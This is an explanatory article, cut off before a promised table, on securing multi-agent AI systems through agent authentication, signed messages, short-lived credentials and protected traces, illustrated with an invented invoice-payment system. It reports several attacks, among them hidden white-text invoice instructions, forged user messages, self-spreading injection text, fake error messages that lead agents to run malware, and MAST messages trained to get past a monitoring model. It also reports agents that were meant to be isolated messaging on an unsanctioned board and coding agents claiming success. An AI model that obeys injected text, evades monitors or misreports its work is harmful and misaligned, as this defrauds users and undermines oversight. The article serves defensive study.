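# Securing communication between AI agents: authentication, limited credentials and protected debug traces

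## How cooperating agents exchange messages, use credentials and leave traces

An AI agent is a program in which a language model chooses actions and carries them out through tools, such as a mailbox, a database or a payment service. A multi-agent system consists of several agents that work on one task by sending each other messages. The Australian Cyber Security Centre (2026) describes agentic systems as working toward outcomes with limited human oversight, and notes that some create their own subtasks or sub-agents. Like other networked software, these systems depend on messages, credentials that give access to services, and records of what happened. In an agentic system, however, a language model decides how to use them, and anyone who can add text to the model's input can influence its decisions.

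### The agent loop and the handing over of work

A language model on its own only produces text. To turn that text into action, a surrounding program runs a loop that Dantuluri and Sundi (2026), in *Delegation Without Trust*, describe as plan, act and observe. The program first assembles a prompt from the developer's standing instructions (the system prompt), the user's request and a list of available tools. The model then either answers the request or names a tool and the values to pass to it. If it names a tool, the program calls the tool, adds the result to the prompt and runs the model again. *On Understanding, Identifying, and Mitigating Vulnerabilities in Agentic Large Language Models* (Hossain, Hossain and Ansari, 2025) credits an early framework, ReAct, with making this loop practical. The text that accumulates over the rounds, called the agent's context, mixes sentences from the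 developer, the user and every document the agent has fetched.

In a multi-agent system, an orchestrator divides the task and sends parts of it to sub-agents. Each sub-agent runs its own loop with its own context and tools. The orchestrator's message enters the sub-agent's context as text, and the sub-agent's answer enters the orchestrator's context the same way, so a document that one agent reads can affect what another agent does. The delegation chain is the sequence from the user through each agent that acts on the user's authority.

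Two open standards cover these connections. According to IBM's *What is A2A protocol (Agent2Agent)?*, Anthropic introduced the Model Context Protocol (MCP) in 2024 and Google launched Agent2Agent (A2A) in April 2025. The Linux Foundation now hosts A2A. The A2A Project's *A2A and MCP* recommends MCP for connecting agents to tools and A2A for connecting agents to each other.

Under the Model Context Protocol (MCP), the application that contains the model is the host, and it opens a separate client for each server, a program that offers tools or data. The protocol's *Architecture* (2026) assigns most of the security work to the host, which controls connections, handles the user's consent and keeps the full conversation. Each server should receive only the context it needs and should not see into other servers. The developers of each host have to build the separation that the standard prescribes.

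According to the Agentic AI Foundation, A2A uses four kinds of object: the Agent Card, the task, the message and the artifact. The Agent Card is a file in which an agent states its name, address, skills and login requirements. Another agent reads the card and sends a message. A task is the work itself, with an identifier and a state that both agents can follow, and an artifact is what the task produces.

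### Credentials and traces

A credential is data that a program presents to a service, which uses it to check who is asking (authentication) and decide what they may do (authorization). *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (Booth, Fisher and colleagues, 2026), a draft for the US standards institute NIST, explains that MCP relies on OAuth for this. OAuth is a standard for issuing tokens, which a program presents in place of the user's password. A token has a scope (what it permits) and an audience (the service it is for). The simplest kind is a bearer token, which works for anyone who holds it.

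Scope is harder to choose for agents than for ordinary software. An administrator can list a payroll program's calls in advance because it makes the same ones every month. Booth and colleagues ask the industry, as an open question, how to establish the least privilege an agent needs when its actions "might not be fully predictable when deployed".

A trace is the stored record of an agent's run, and a span is one step within it, such as a model call or a message to another agent. Engineers need traces because an agent that goes wrong often finishes without an error, and only the trace shows which text led it to the wrong action. Security teams need them too. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 post for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), David C advises logging enough to spot suspicious activity, potentially including the model's full input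 and output. He expects attackers to need several tries, so failed tool calls can give an early warning. A trace that includes the model's full input also contains a copy of everything the agent read.

### One invoice in an expense system

This section's example is an invented expense system with an orchestrator, a mail agent that reads the accounts mailbox, a payment agent that pays invoices through the bank, and a web page where engineers view traces. The agents talk to each other over A2A and reach the mailbox and the bank through MCP servers. In the hurriedly built first version, the mail agent and the payment agent each hold a bearer token valid for months, every agent acts on any message that reaches its address, and the traces store everything. The system also relies on the model's own judgement about which actions to take. Dantuluri and Sundi describe both this reliance and the use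 of long-lived tokens as prevailing practice.

On Monday a paper supplier emails an invoice for €1,840. An accounts clerk signs in and asks the orchestrator to pay the day's invoices.

| Step | Message | Credential | Record |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. The clerk makes the request | Clerk to orchestrator: pay today's invoices | The clerk's login | The request, which opens the trace |
| 2. The orchestrator delegates the search | Orchestrator to mail agent: find today's invoices | None | The text of the message |
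| 3. The mail agent opens the mailbox | Mailbox server to mail agent: the supplier's email | Mailbox token | The whole email and its attachment |
| 4. The mail agent reports back | Mail agent to orchestrator: supplier, amount, account number | None | The extracted details |
| 5. The orchestrator orders the payment | Orchestrator to payment agent: pay €1,840 to this account | None | The message and the model output behind it |
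| 6. The payment agent pays | Payment agent to bank server: the transfer order | Payment token | The call, with the token if the logging code copies whole requests |
| 7. An engineer reviews the run | None | The engineer's login | The full trace, sent to the engineer's browser |

At steps 2, 4 and 5, the receiving agent cannot check who sent the message. A stranger's words enter the system only at step 3, but the mail agent's report carries part of them to the orchestrator and from there to the payment agent.

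### Why a model cannot reliably tell instructions from data

Prompt injection is text in a message, document or tool result that makes a model follow an attacker's instructions. In David C's example, a candidate hides a line in a CV telling a recruitment system that scores CVs to approve it for interview, and the model acts on the line as though the recruiter had written it. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (2026) reports on a public competition with 41 such scenarios, with the hostile text in places an outsider could plausibly reach, such as code comments and product reviews. One possible goal is to make an email-sorting agent mark a message about a contract deadline as read, so that the user misses it.

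An agent that obeys such text becomes a confused deputy, a program that an attacker tricks into using its legitimate authority for someone else. Dantuluri and Sundi trace the idea to a 1988 paper by N. Hardy, and the Model Context Protocol (2026) warns of a version that involves stolen authorization codes and MCP servers that connect a client to another company's service. Programmers can fix that conventional kind of flaw, but David C calls language models "inherently confusable" because he sees no equivalent fix for them.

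He starts by comparing language models with databases. In an SQL injection attack, someone types a database command into a web form and the database executes it. Programmers prevent this with parameterized queries, which send the command and the user's input to the database separately, so the database never runs the input as a command. A language model has no such separation, because the system prompt, the clerk's request and the supplier's email all arrive as one sequence of tokens (short pieces of text), and the model predicts the next token from the whole sequence. A developer can put markers around the email, and training can make the model less likely to follow commands between them. But the markers are also tokens, and training the model to ignore those commands does not guarantee that it will.

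Some attacks mislead agents with false data and contain no instruction that a filter could remove. In *Agent Data Injection Attacks are Realistic Threats to AI Agents*, Choi, Kim and colleagues (2026) used such attacks and found vulnerabilities that could let an attacker run code remotely in widely used products, including Claude Code, Codex and Gemini CLI. In the expense system, a similar attack would be an invoice with the supplier's real name and a fraudster's account number.

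In *AI Agents May Always Fall for Prompt Injections*, Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian (2026) go further and question whether separation is the right goal. Useful agents have to act on what other people write. If an email truthfully says that a department head has approved a refund, an agent that ignores the statement fails at its job. The security problem is determining whether the statement is true, which the agent cannot do from the email alone.

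In one test, an attacking model wrote emails meant to make an email assistant built on Claude Sonnet 4.6 send a reply, although the user had authorized the assistant only to read. The attacker revised its emails in up to 15 rounds, with three separate attempts at each of 150 scenarios. It succeeded in 96.7% of scenarios, compared with 0.67% for the emails before any revision. The most common trick was to quote a forged earlier message from the user inside the thread. The best of these emails also worked unchanged on GPT-5.4 in 63.3% of cases. The attacker received the assistant's system prompt at the start, which many outsiders would not have, and the models tested are no longer the newest.

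The paper adds an argument that does not depend on any particular model. It considers two situations that look identical to the agent, one in which the clerk approved a new account number and one in which an attacker forged the approval. Since the agent sees the same text in both, it must pay with the same probability *p*. It then carries out the attack with probability *p* and blocks the genuine request with probability 1 − *p*, so lowering one error raises the other by the same amount. The argument holds only where the agent cannot distinguish the two situations, and Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian do not claim that such a pair always exists. A signature that only the clerk could have made, or a phone call to the supplier, would let the agent distinguish them.

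### Four attackers

**The forger** fakes or alters messages between agents. To do this, the forger must be able to reach the payment agent's address or intercept traffic on the network between the agents. In the first version of the expense system, one forged step 5 message sends €1,840, or a larger sum if the payment token allows it, to an account the forger chooses. The model behaves as its developers intended, because the forged order looks like every other order from the orchestrator. Forgery can be very simple. *Caging the Agents* (2026) recounts a case, documented by Shapira and colleagues, in which an impostor took over an agent's identity and governance structure by changing a display name across channels.

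**The injector** needs only the address of the accounts mailbox. Text in an email at step 3 can make the mail agent report a false account number at step 4, and the orchestrator then sends the payment agent a fully authentic message that orders the wrong payment. An injector can also attack the machine the mail agent runs on. *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (Australian Cyber Security Centre, 2026) gives the example of phishing emails that get an email-monitoring agent to download malware. CISA (2026), the US cybersecurity agency, lists the document as joint guidance from six agencies in five countries.

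A thief who steals a credential can use it without the agents. With the payment token, the thief can order transfers from any computer until the token expires or the company revokes it, which in this system could take months. The mailbox token gives access to all the company's correspondence with its suppliers.

**The reader** is an attacker who gains access to the trace page or the storage behind it. Dantuluri and Sundi include no such attacker among the four adversaries in their threat model, which treats records as evidence that nobody should be able to alter. In the expense system, the reader can collect invoices and bank details from every past run without sending a message. If the logging code copied the payment token at step 6, the reader can also do whatever the thief can. The system prompts would give an injector the same advantage that the attacking model had in Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian's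 test.

### The untrusted-model assumption

Under the untrusted-model assumption, an assessor supposes that the attacker already controls everything an agent's model outputs, and asks what the rest of the system would then permit. Assessors commonly send the model a set of hostile inputs and count how many succeed, but under this assumption the count is irrelevant. Dantuluri and Sundi apply the assumption in a study of an authorization broker. They accept a system only if a fully hijacked agent cannot exceed the authority explicitly delegated to it, cannot use a stolen credential outside the program it belongs to, and leaves a trail that ties its actions to that agent.

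Checking what a hijacked agent can do is a stricter test than measuring how often it resists attacks, because an agent that resists most attacks may still have no limit on the damage when one succeeds. A payment agent may resist 99 hostile emails out of 100, but the hundredth can still exploit a token that can pay any sum to anyone. The resistance rate also depends on how the attacks are written. In Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian's experiment, the attack success rate rose from under 1% to nearly 97% when only the emails changed and the model stayed the same. Limits enforced by ordinary code outside the model do not change with the attacker's wording.

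Suppose an attacker writes the payment agent's output at step 6. In the first version of the system, the blast radius (everything an attacker can reach after taking over one component) is the whole bank account. The company could add a policy enforcement point, a component outside the model that allows or refuses each action, and have it check every transfer against a list of approved invoices and account numbers. The hijacked agent could then make only payments that match the list.

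Dantuluri and Sundi work for VotalAI, a company that sells controls of this type, and ran their study without a live model. But public bodies with nothing to sell have taken a similar position. David C tells designers to assume that an injection gives the attacker direct access to every tool the model can call, and to rely on safeguards that contain no language model. Under the six-agency guidance, as CyberScoop reports, system designers, not the agent, decide which actions need a human's approval. Most research has focused instead on attacks against the model itself. Of the 85 papers from 2023 to 2025 that Hossain and colleagues reviewed, about two thirds dealt with ways of fooling the model, such as prompt injection, and under 5% with the misuse of tools and code that can follow.

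A design based on this assumption still relies on the enforcement point and the servers that issue identities, so an attacker who takes over any of them defeats the design. The design also does not stop a hijacked agent from misusing its legitimate authority. If the approved list contains a fraudulent invoice, the enforcement point will let the payment through. Stricter rules would catch more of these cases but also delay more genuine invoices, so a model that is hard to mislead is still useful even if the system does not depend on the model being so.

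## Authenticating agents and signing their messages

Nothing in the first version of the expense system stops a forged payment order, and many real systems have the same weakness. According to Hossain and colleagues, agents typically exchange messages without cryptographic authentication and often judge another agent's identity from the conversation and role descriptions, which an attacker can imitate. Cryptography lets the payment agent check that an order came from the orchestrator, that nobody changed it on the way, and that it is not a copy of an earlier order.

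### What an attacker gains by altering messages

*Red-Teaming LLM Multi-Agent Systems via Communication Attacks* (He, Lin and colleagues, February 2025) tests an attack called Agent-in-the-Middle, in which the attacker controls the messages going to a single agent, the victim. The attacker knows the task but not which models the agents use or how the agents are connected. A separate language model reads each intercepted message, judges how far its previous instructions have moved the victim toward the attacker's goal, and writes new instructions. The victim then spreads the effect through its own messages, although the attacker never changes its program or system prompt.

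The team built its test systems with two frameworks, AutoGen and Camel, and ran every agent on GPT-4o. The attacker tried to make the system refuse all work in some runs and produce a specific wrong result in others. For multiple-choice exam questions, the wrong result was an answer four letters away from the one the system would have chosen. For programming problems, it was code with an added function that scans the names of the user's files. The attack succeeded in more than 40% of cases in every combination of framework, task and structure, and in more than 70% in most combinations.

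The attack's success depended heavily on how the agents were connected. When three agents passed work down a chain, the attacker got the specific wrong result they wanted in 77% to 98% of cases. Structures in which agents discussed the answer resisted the attack better on exam questions, probably because unaffected agents could object. Targeting a later speaker also helped the attacker in one AutoGen system where all three agents talked to each other. Success on biology questions rose from 43.9% to 95.3% when the attacker targeted the third speaker instead of the second. The expense system works much like a chain, and the payment order at step 5 is its last message before the money moves.

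He and colleagues also attacked two existing software-writing systems. MetaGPT, whose agents work in a chain, produced the attacker's code in at least 75% of cases, whichever agent was the victim. ChatDev never did so when the victim was one of its two planning agents, but did in 45% to 69% of cases when the victim took part in coding. The researchers attribute the planning agents' resistance to ChatDev's fixed goal and output for each phase, which left those agents little room to pass on anything else.

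These attacks used openly persuasive text, which a monitoring model might notice. *Attack the Messages, Not the Agents* (Yan, Zhou et al., August 2025) presented MAST, a framework that spreads small changes over several rounds of messages. The researchers first ran a tree search over possible sequences of changes and scored the effect of each step. They then trained a small model, Llama-3.1-8B, to prefer the higher-scoring steps. Each altered message also had to stay close to the original in meaning and style.

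The MAST attack reached its goal in 71.8% to 95.3% of cases against agents running on Llama-3.1-70B. A defending model inspected every message, and MAST scored 67.5% to 82.6% for evading it, compared with 12.1% to 48.5% for Agent-in-the-Middle in the same tests. Most of MAST's success came from training, since the untrained version succeeded in only about a third of cases. However, the attacking model set its own goal for each task, so the goals may have been easy.

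Agent-in-the-Middle also works on models newer than GPT-4o and Llama 3.1. In *MIRROR*, Lun, Kolte and colleagues (2026) rebuilt the attack from its published description and ran it in October 2026 on Gemma-4-31B-it and Gemini 2.5 Pro. With AutoGen, the attack succeeded on every programming problem in every structure. With Camel, its success rate on exam questions ranged from 1.4% to 89.8%, and the team found no pattern that would let a designer predict safety from the structure. MetaGPT on Gemini 2.5 Pro failed in 90% of cases on one set of programming problems and in 100% on the other. The team treats the absolute figures as indicative only, because the original attack code is not public.

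All three teams gave the attacker access to the messages, so their figures measure how much damage interception does, not how often it happens. Yan and colleagues note that frameworks such as AutoGen and MetaGPT mostly run their agents inside one software environment, where messages are function calls or pass between local processes. The danger of interception grows when a company spreads its agents over several machines or connects them through someone else's service.

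One possible defence is a second language model that judges each message and blocks suspicious ones. In Lun and colleagues' tests, such a judge almost eliminated the attack in most settings, but it also blocked up to 44.2% of legitimate outputs and, in the MetaGPT test, multiplied token use by 35. MAST's results suggest that a careful attacker can still get past a judge. A cryptographic check fails if even one protected character has changed, however natural the text looks.

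### Proving which program is calling

Most of these checks rely on a pair of keys. The owner keeps the private key secret and uses it to sign data, and anyone with the matching public key can verify the signature. The receiver also needs to know whose public key it is. It can learn this from a certificate, a file in which a certificate authority (an organization or service the receiver trusts) confirms that a key belongs to a particular name.

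**Mutual TLS** protects a connection. In ordinary TLS, the protocol browsers use for secure websites, the server presents a certificate and signs part of the opening exchange to prove that it holds the matching private key. In mutual TLS, the client does the same. When the orchestrator connects, the payment agent checks that the caller's certificate comes from a trusted authority, has not expired and names the orchestrator, and that the caller holds the key. The orchestrator makes the same checks on the payment agent. A stranger who knows the payment agent's address can no longer place an order, and someone tapping the network can't read the traffic or change it unnoticed.

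TLS protects a message only until it reaches the other end of the connection. Companies often put a gateway or message broker between agents, and many of these end the TLS connection, read the message and open a new connection to the recipient. Whoever controls the gateway can change the message before forwarding it. Lun and colleagues had this situation in mind when they argued that TLS is not enough for agents that communicate through third-party services.

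**Workload identity** addresses an earlier problem, which is how each agent gets its key and certificate in the first place. If an engineer copies a private key into a configuration file, anyone who reads the file can pose as the agent. NIST warns in *Back to the Future*, an August 2026 post, that people often leave API keys (fixed passwords for programs) and tokens unprotected in configuration files and logs. The SPIFFE standard defines identities for running programs, and SPIRE is software that issues them. For the payment agent, SPIRE works as follows:

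1. An administrator registers a name for the payment agent and the conditions a program must meet to receive it, such as a particular container image and service account.
2. The SPIRE server checks the machine, for example with a document that the cloud provider has signed or with a security chip.
3. A helper program on the machine asks the operating system or the container platform which program is requesting an identity. SPIRE calls this helper an agent, although it contains no language model.
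4. If the program meets the conditions, the server issues a certificate, by default for one hour, and the helper renews it before it expires.

The payment agent needs no stored password to start this process, and a stolen certificate and key soon stop working. The certificate shows that the program met the registered conditions when it received its identity, but this evidence is only as reliable as the SPIRE server, the administrators who write the conditions, and the machine. An attacker with full control of the machine can obtain the identity of any program running on it.

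Workload identity also works at the level of programs, which is sometimes too coarse for agents. If the mail agent and the payment agent run in one process, SPIRE cannot tell them apart. It may also miss a change to the system prompt or the model if the container image stays the same. Coalition for Secure AI's *agentic identity and access control* (2026) proposes giving each agent a short-lived identity tied to verifiable claims, such as a signature on its current code and model, and having services check the claims at every critical operation. These checks would catch a replaced model but not an agent misled by a hostile email, because that agent's code and model are still the approved ones.

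**A signed token** carries an identity through gateways that end the TLS connection. An identity service signs a statement of who the token is about, which service it is for and when it expires. The payment agent can verify this statement with the identity service's public key, without contacting the identity service. If the token is a bearer token, however, this check does not show that the caller is the program named in it. Tokens bound to their holder's key, which fall under limited credentials, solve this problem. But an ordinary token's signature still does not cover the message sent with it, so a hostile gateway could change the payment amount without altering the token.

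| Method | What the receiver learns | Whom the receiver must trust | What remains open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mutual TLS | The program at the other end of the connection holds the key for the named certificate | The certificate authority, and any gateway that ends the connection | Who wrote a message that came through a gateway |
| SPIFFE/SPIRE | The program met the registered conditions when it received its identity | The SPIRE server, its administrators and the machine | Whether the agent's instructions or model have changed |
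| Signed bearer token | An identity service made these statements, and nobody has altered them | The identity service, and everyone who handles the token | Whether the caller is the program named in the token, and whether the message is intact |

The methods work best together. SPIRE can supply the certificates for mutual TLS, and a token can add details that a certificate lacks, such as which user the agent is working for. If a gateway can read and change the traffic, the orchestrator also has to sign the message.

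### Signing one payment order

At step 5 of the expense example, the orchestrator tells the payment agent to pay €1,840 to the paper supplier. A signature covering only "pay €1,840" would stop an attacker from changing the amount, but they could still send the same order twice or deliver it to the wrong agent. The signature therefore has to cover several other fields.

| Field | Value in the example | What it prevents |
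|---|---|---|
| Sender and key number | Orchestrator, key 7 | Someone else posing as the orchestrator |
| Recipient | The live payment agent | Misdirection, such as forwarding an order meant for the test system |
| Payment details | €1,840 and the supplier's account number | Alteration of the amount or the account |
| Invoice number | The number on Monday's invoice | Paying one invoice through two separate orders |
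| Task identifier | The clerk's request on Monday | Moving a genuine order into another task |
| Nonce | A random value, used once | Replay of the same message |
| Issue and expiry times | 10:02 and 10:04 | Late delivery of an order that the attacker held back |

Before signing, the orchestrator's software has to turn the fields into a fixed sequence of bytes, a step called canonicalization. Without it, two programs can space or arrange the same data differently, and the signature would then fail even though nobody had tampered with the order. The software then signs the bytes with the orchestrator's private key and sends the signature with the order. Ordinary code should do all of this, so that the model never has access to the key.

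The payment agent's software makes six checks before its own model reads the order:

1. It looks up key 7 in its own list of trusted keys and accepts only the signature method registered for that key. It ignores any public key that comes with the message, since a forger would simply supply one that fits.
2. It verifies the signature. If someone has changed €1,840 to €18,400, the check fails.
3. It compares the recipient field with its own name.
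4. It checks the issue and expiry times, allowing a few seconds for clocks that disagree.
5. It searches its memory of recent nonces. If the nonce is new, it stores it in the same indivisible operation, so that two copies arriving together cannot both pass.
6. It checks that the task is still open, that the orchestrator may order payments within it, and that nobody has paid the invoice yet.

The software verifies each signature before storing the nonce, because otherwise anyone could fill its memory with junk. The expiry time also limits how many nonces the payment agent has to remember. At ten messages a second, with two minutes of validity and 30 seconds' allowance for clock differences, it has to remember about 1,500. If the company runs several copies of the payment agent, they need a shared memory of nonces, or an attacker could send the same order to each copy.

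Network failures complicate replay protection. Suppose the payment agent carries out the order but its answer gets lost. If the orchestrator sends the same message again, the payment agent should recognize the nonce and return its stored answer without paying again. If the orchestrator writes a new order with a new nonce, the payment agent can recognize the duplicate only by its invoice number. The payment agent should also sign its answers and include the order's nonce in them. Otherwise an attacker could replay an old "paid" answer in reply to a new order.

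The core A2A protocol does not provide such a signature for messages. A company can add one through an A2A extension, or use HTTP Message Signatures, a general internet standard for signing parts of a web request. The receiving agent assigns a new task's identifier, so the signed fields of the opening message cannot include it. The orchestrator can include its own reference to the clerk's request instead.

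Lun and colleagues propose MIRROR, a defence that needs no keys. They consider private keys a burden to issue, store and replace across many organizations, and they doubt that agent frameworks are a good place to keep them, because the frameworks' components are prone to leaking context. In MIRROR, the sender transmits one message over several routes, such as different gateways. With five routes, three carry the full message and two carry only a digest, a short value computed from the message. The receiver accepts the message if at least three routes yield the same digest, so an attacker who controls only two routes can alter the copies there but cannot get the altered message accepted.

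In the tests, attacks always failed when the attacker held at most two routes and always succeeded when the attacker held three or more, which Lun and colleagues say follows from the design. The main uncertainty is whether the routes are independent, which the experiment did not test because all five ran over one shared backend. Five routes through a single provider give no protection against that provider. Splitting them two, two and one across three providers protects against the compromise of any one provider, but two providers may rent the same infrastructure without their customers knowing. MIRROR also does not identify the sender, because anyone can compute a digest.

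Within one company, signatures seem a better choice than MIRROR because SPIRE already automates issuing and replacing keys, and a signature still works if an attacker controls every route. Lun and colleagues did not test MIRROR against signatures. MIRROR may be useful where organizations cannot agree on whose keys to trust.

Both defences assume that the sending agent has not been compromised. An order based on the injector's false account number will still carry a valid signature and pass all six checks.

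### What a signed Agent Card proves

A2A agents get each other's addresses from Agent Cards, so an attacker who replaces a card can redirect every later message without breaking any encryption. The A2A specification, which reached version 1.0 in March 2026 and version 1.0.1 in May, therefore defines a way to sign cards.

The agent's provider leaves out the card's signature section, converts the rest into a fixed sequence of bytes and signs those bytes, so one signature covers the name, address, skills and login requirements. The provider lists the signature method and the key alongside the signature, and may add a web address where clients can download the public key. A card can carry several signatures, which helps when a provider is changing keys.

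Signing a card is optional, and the specification recommends but does not require that clients verify a signature before they trust a card. If a client accepts whatever key address the card gives, an attacker who replaces the card can sign the new version with their own key, add the address of that key, and pass the check. The client has to take the key from a list it already trusts, or at least accept only keys from the provider's known domain. The signature on an old card also still verifies after the agent has moved to a new address, so a client should fetch cards afresh from the provider and reject keys that the provider has withdrawn.

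Suppose the paper supplier sets up a billing agent, and its signed card lists "submit invoices" as a skill. A valid signature shows the expense company that the supplier published the card, but not that a particular caller is the billing agent, since anyone can download the card and send a copy. The caller must authenticate separately, using a method listed on the receiving agent's card, such as mutual TLS or an OAuth token. The supplier also wrote the list of skills itself, and no third party has checked it.

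Authenticating as the billing agent does not entitle a caller to a payment. The expense company must decide what the supplier's agent may do. It might let the agent submit invoices and ask about their status, but never change an account number. The company should keep these permissions in its own rules, because if the receiving agent took them from the caller's card, any supplier could grant itself any permission.

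### Recognizing agents from other organizations

One SPIRE server can certify the identities of all the agents inside the expense company. The supplier's billing agent has an identity from a different system, so the company needs a reason to trust that identity.

With **certificates**, each company can accept the other's certificate authority. SPIFFE supports this through federation, in which two organizations exchange the public keys of their identity servers. The company should accept the supplier's authority only for names in the supplier's domain, because otherwise the supplier could issue an identity for the company's orchestrator. Each pair of organizations needs its own arrangement, so 20 companies would need up to 190 arrangements. A public certificate authority reduces that number, but its certificate usually confirms only that someone controls an internet domain and does not identify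 the agent using it.

**A central registry** replaces the many arrangements with one. SAGA, which Syros, Suri and colleagues presented at the NDSS security conference in 2026, is a detailed design for one. Users register their agents with a service called the Provider and set rules on who may contact them. Before the billing agent first contacts the mail agent, it asks the Provider, which checks the mail agent's rules. If they allow the contact, the billing agent receives what it needs to set up a shared key with the mail agent, and the mail agent issues it a token with an expiry time and a maximum number of uses. The two then talk directly until the token runs out.

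SAGA gives the owner of an agent a single place to change its rules or shut it down. Existing tokens may continue to work until they expire, so shorter token lifetimes let the owner's changes take effect sooner but require more requests to the Provider. In tests with agents in different locations and several language models, Syros and colleagues measured little delay and no loss in the quality of the agents' work. The main drawback is dependence on the organization that runs the Provider. Agents can't make first contact with each other when the Provider is down, and its operator can see which agents try to do so. An attacker who took over the Provider could also stop it from applying the users' rules. Competing companies would have to agree on who runs the Provider before they could use SAGA together.

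**Decentralized identifiers** let an organization create names for its agents without asking a registry. Software looks up the identifier to find a document listing its public keys. Some versions keep this document on the organization's website and others on a distributed ledger. The identifier by itself proves only that the caller controls a key listed in the document. A fraudster can create one as easily as the supplier can, so the expense company needs a signed statement that the identifier belongs to the supplier. That statement must come from someone the company trusts, such as a business register or its own purchasing department.

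SpruceID, which sells digital identity software, wants to extend signing to authorization policies and make them portable, so that different systems can check them independently. This would help companies that don't share an identity provider, but each company would still have to decide whose signatures to accept.

Certificates require the least new infrastructure for an exchange with a few known suppliers. A registry makes more sense for a large group with an operator that everyone accepts. Decentralized identifiers suit a changing set of partners, if someone vouches for them. In all three cases, one organization ultimately relies on another's word that a key belongs to a certain agent.

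### NIST's project on agent identity

In the February 2026 concept paper, Booth and colleagues propose that NIST's National Cybersecurity Center of Excellence demonstrate how existing identity standards apply to agents. The project would build examples from commercially available products and publish a practice guide. The candidate standards include MCP, OAuth, SPIFFE/SPIRE, and SCIM, which automates creating and removing accounts. The project would cover how to identify agents, manage their permissions, link each agent to the user it acts for, log its actions, and track the data it receives.

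The paper leaves open whether an agent's identity should be permanent or last only for one task, whether it should be tied to particular hardware or software, and what counts as strong authentication for an agent. It also leaves open how organizations should issue, update and revoke agents' keys. The first phase focuses on agents inside enterprises and excludes external agents from untrusted sources. That scope would include the expense company's three agents but not an unknown supplier's billing agent.

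Galluzzo (2026) reports in *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity* that the paper drew more than 600 formal responses. The August post, which drew on those responses, criticizes giving agents their users' passwords and calls for each agent to have its own identifier and credentials, bound to the person or system that operates it. In September, NIST (2026) finalized guidelines for software in general on protecting identity and access tokens from misuse.

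*Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems* (Booth, 2026) set out ten principles in October. According to the summary in Biometric Update's *NIST sets 10 principles for AI agent identity and authorization*, every agent should have its own accountable identity, distinct from the people it works for and traceable to whoever launched it. The principles cover both consumer and enterprise uses. Biometric Update also reports that, by NIST's own account, current standards and technology do not yet fully meet all ten.

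By mid-November 2026 the project had not produced its practice guide. NCCoE's project page, *Software and SI Agent Identity and Authorization*, lists the project as soliciting comments and provides a summary of the earlier responses. "SI" stands for "super intelligence", the term US federal agencies have used for AI since an executive order in September. The center now takes comments on a rolling basis as it releases material. Organizations that deploy agents today can use the standards on NIST's list, but NIST does not yet have a tested design for them to follow.

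### Channels outside the design

Authentication covers only the channels that a designer provided. If the mail agent and the payment agent can both write to a shared folder, one can leave text there for the other without triggering the payment agent's six checks. According to the evaluation organization METR, about 1,200 OpenAI agents that were meant to be isolated from each other exchanged over 70,000 messages and files on an unsanctioned board in July 2026. Signatures on the approved channels would not have stopped them. A company therefore has to restrict where each agent can write and which addresses it can reach, as well as sign the messages it knows about.

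## Handling authentic messages that carry hostile instructions

An attacker who cannot forge a signature can still email hostile instructions to an agent. Suppose Monday's invoice comes from a fraudster who has copied the paper supplier's letterhead and added an instruction in white type on a white background. The instruction is for any program processing the invoice to report a new account number and describe the change as already approved. The clerk would not see it, but the mail agent's model reads it with the rest of the text. The mail agent obeys, and its software signs the report. The orchestrator verifies the signature, accepts the report and sends the payment agent a signed order to pay €1,840 into the fraudster's account.

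The order passes all six of the payment agent's checks because each agent's software signs whatever its model writes. Nothing in the order shows that the account number came from a stranger's email.

*Beyond Single-Model Injection* (Paul and Nandy, 2026) provides weak evidence that signing messages stops injection between agents. Paul and Nandy report that signing messages and recording their origin cut successful injection from 31% to 2.8%, but they only tested the two measures together, so the origin records may explain part of the drop. They reason that an attacker cannot forge a valid signature for injected instructions, which is true when an outsider slips text into the channel. But in the most successful of their attacks between agents, an already compromised agent puts the hostile text in its own output, which its software would normally sign like any other.

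### How hostile text spreads between agents

In *Prompt Infection*, Lee and Tiwari (2024) gave an early demonstration of prompt injection that spreads by itself. They placed hostile text in an email, a PDF or a web page that the first agent in a chain would read. The text contained instructions for each agent to drop its own task, carry out any part of the attack its tools allowed, and copy the text into its output for the next agent. In the data-theft version, an agent with database access added personal records to the copied text, and an agent that could write code sent the records to an outside address.

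The agents ran on GPT-4o or GPT-3.5 Turbo. When each agent saw only part of the earlier conversation, hostile text that did not copy itself rarely took over more than two agents. The success rate of self-copying text was about 20% lower than when all agents shared the full history. GPT-4o was better at recognizing the attack, but the attack succeeded more often against it overall, because GPT-3.5 often made mistakes in carrying out the instructions.

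Lee and Tiwari also simulated a town where agents talked in random pairs. A single infected agent had infected all 20 by turn 6.3. The spread depended on the agents' memory system, in which a model rated each memory's importance. The hostile text included a request for the top rating, and without that request the infection died out after three turns. Memory is still a weak point in newer models. *Bad Memory* (2026) reports that attacks using hostile entries in an agent's memory files succeeded in 18.3% of trials on Claude Opus 4.7 and 41.6% on GPT-5.5. In one case Opus recognized a planted rule and refused to follow it but left it for the user to delete, so the rule persisted into later sessions.

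Hostile text can pass from one agent to another without copying itself. In *Multi-Agent Systems Execute Arbitrary Malicious Code*, Triedman, Jha and Shmatikov (2025) used web pages and files that contained a fake error message stating that the user had to run a file as a program to view it. The agent that read the page reported the error to the orchestrator, which told another agent to run the file. Running it would have given the attacker remote control of the computer.

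The researchers tested three frameworks (AutoGen, Crew AI and MetaGPT) with models from OpenAI and Google that were current in 2024. The malicious web page succeeded in 45% to 64% of attempts, depending on the framework and orchestrator, while three known prompt injection templates succeeded in at most 1%. GPT-4o never ran such a program when a user asked directly, but it did in 58% to 90% of attempts using the web page. In several runs, the coding agent wrote a warning into the code but still reported success, and the orchestrator then told it to run the code.

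### Forged records in Claude Code and Codex

The best evidence on current models comes from *Only as Safe as the Weakest Agent* (2026), in which Wang and Mannby tested two commercial coding products, Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex. Each product had to answer a question about an invented story by searching a store of files that held the genuine record and forged ones supporting the wrong answer. Most of the forgeries had two flaws that a careful reader could notice: they were dated earlier than the record they supposedly corrected, and they lacked a reference line that every genuine record had.

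The orchestrator, a strong model, read the files itself in some runs and had to send a sub-agent to read them in others. Claude Code used Opus 5 as the orchestrator and Haiku 4.5 as the cheaper sub-agent, and Codex used GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-5.6 Terra in those same roles. The table gives the number of questions, out of 180, on which the forgery changed a correct answer to the wrong one.

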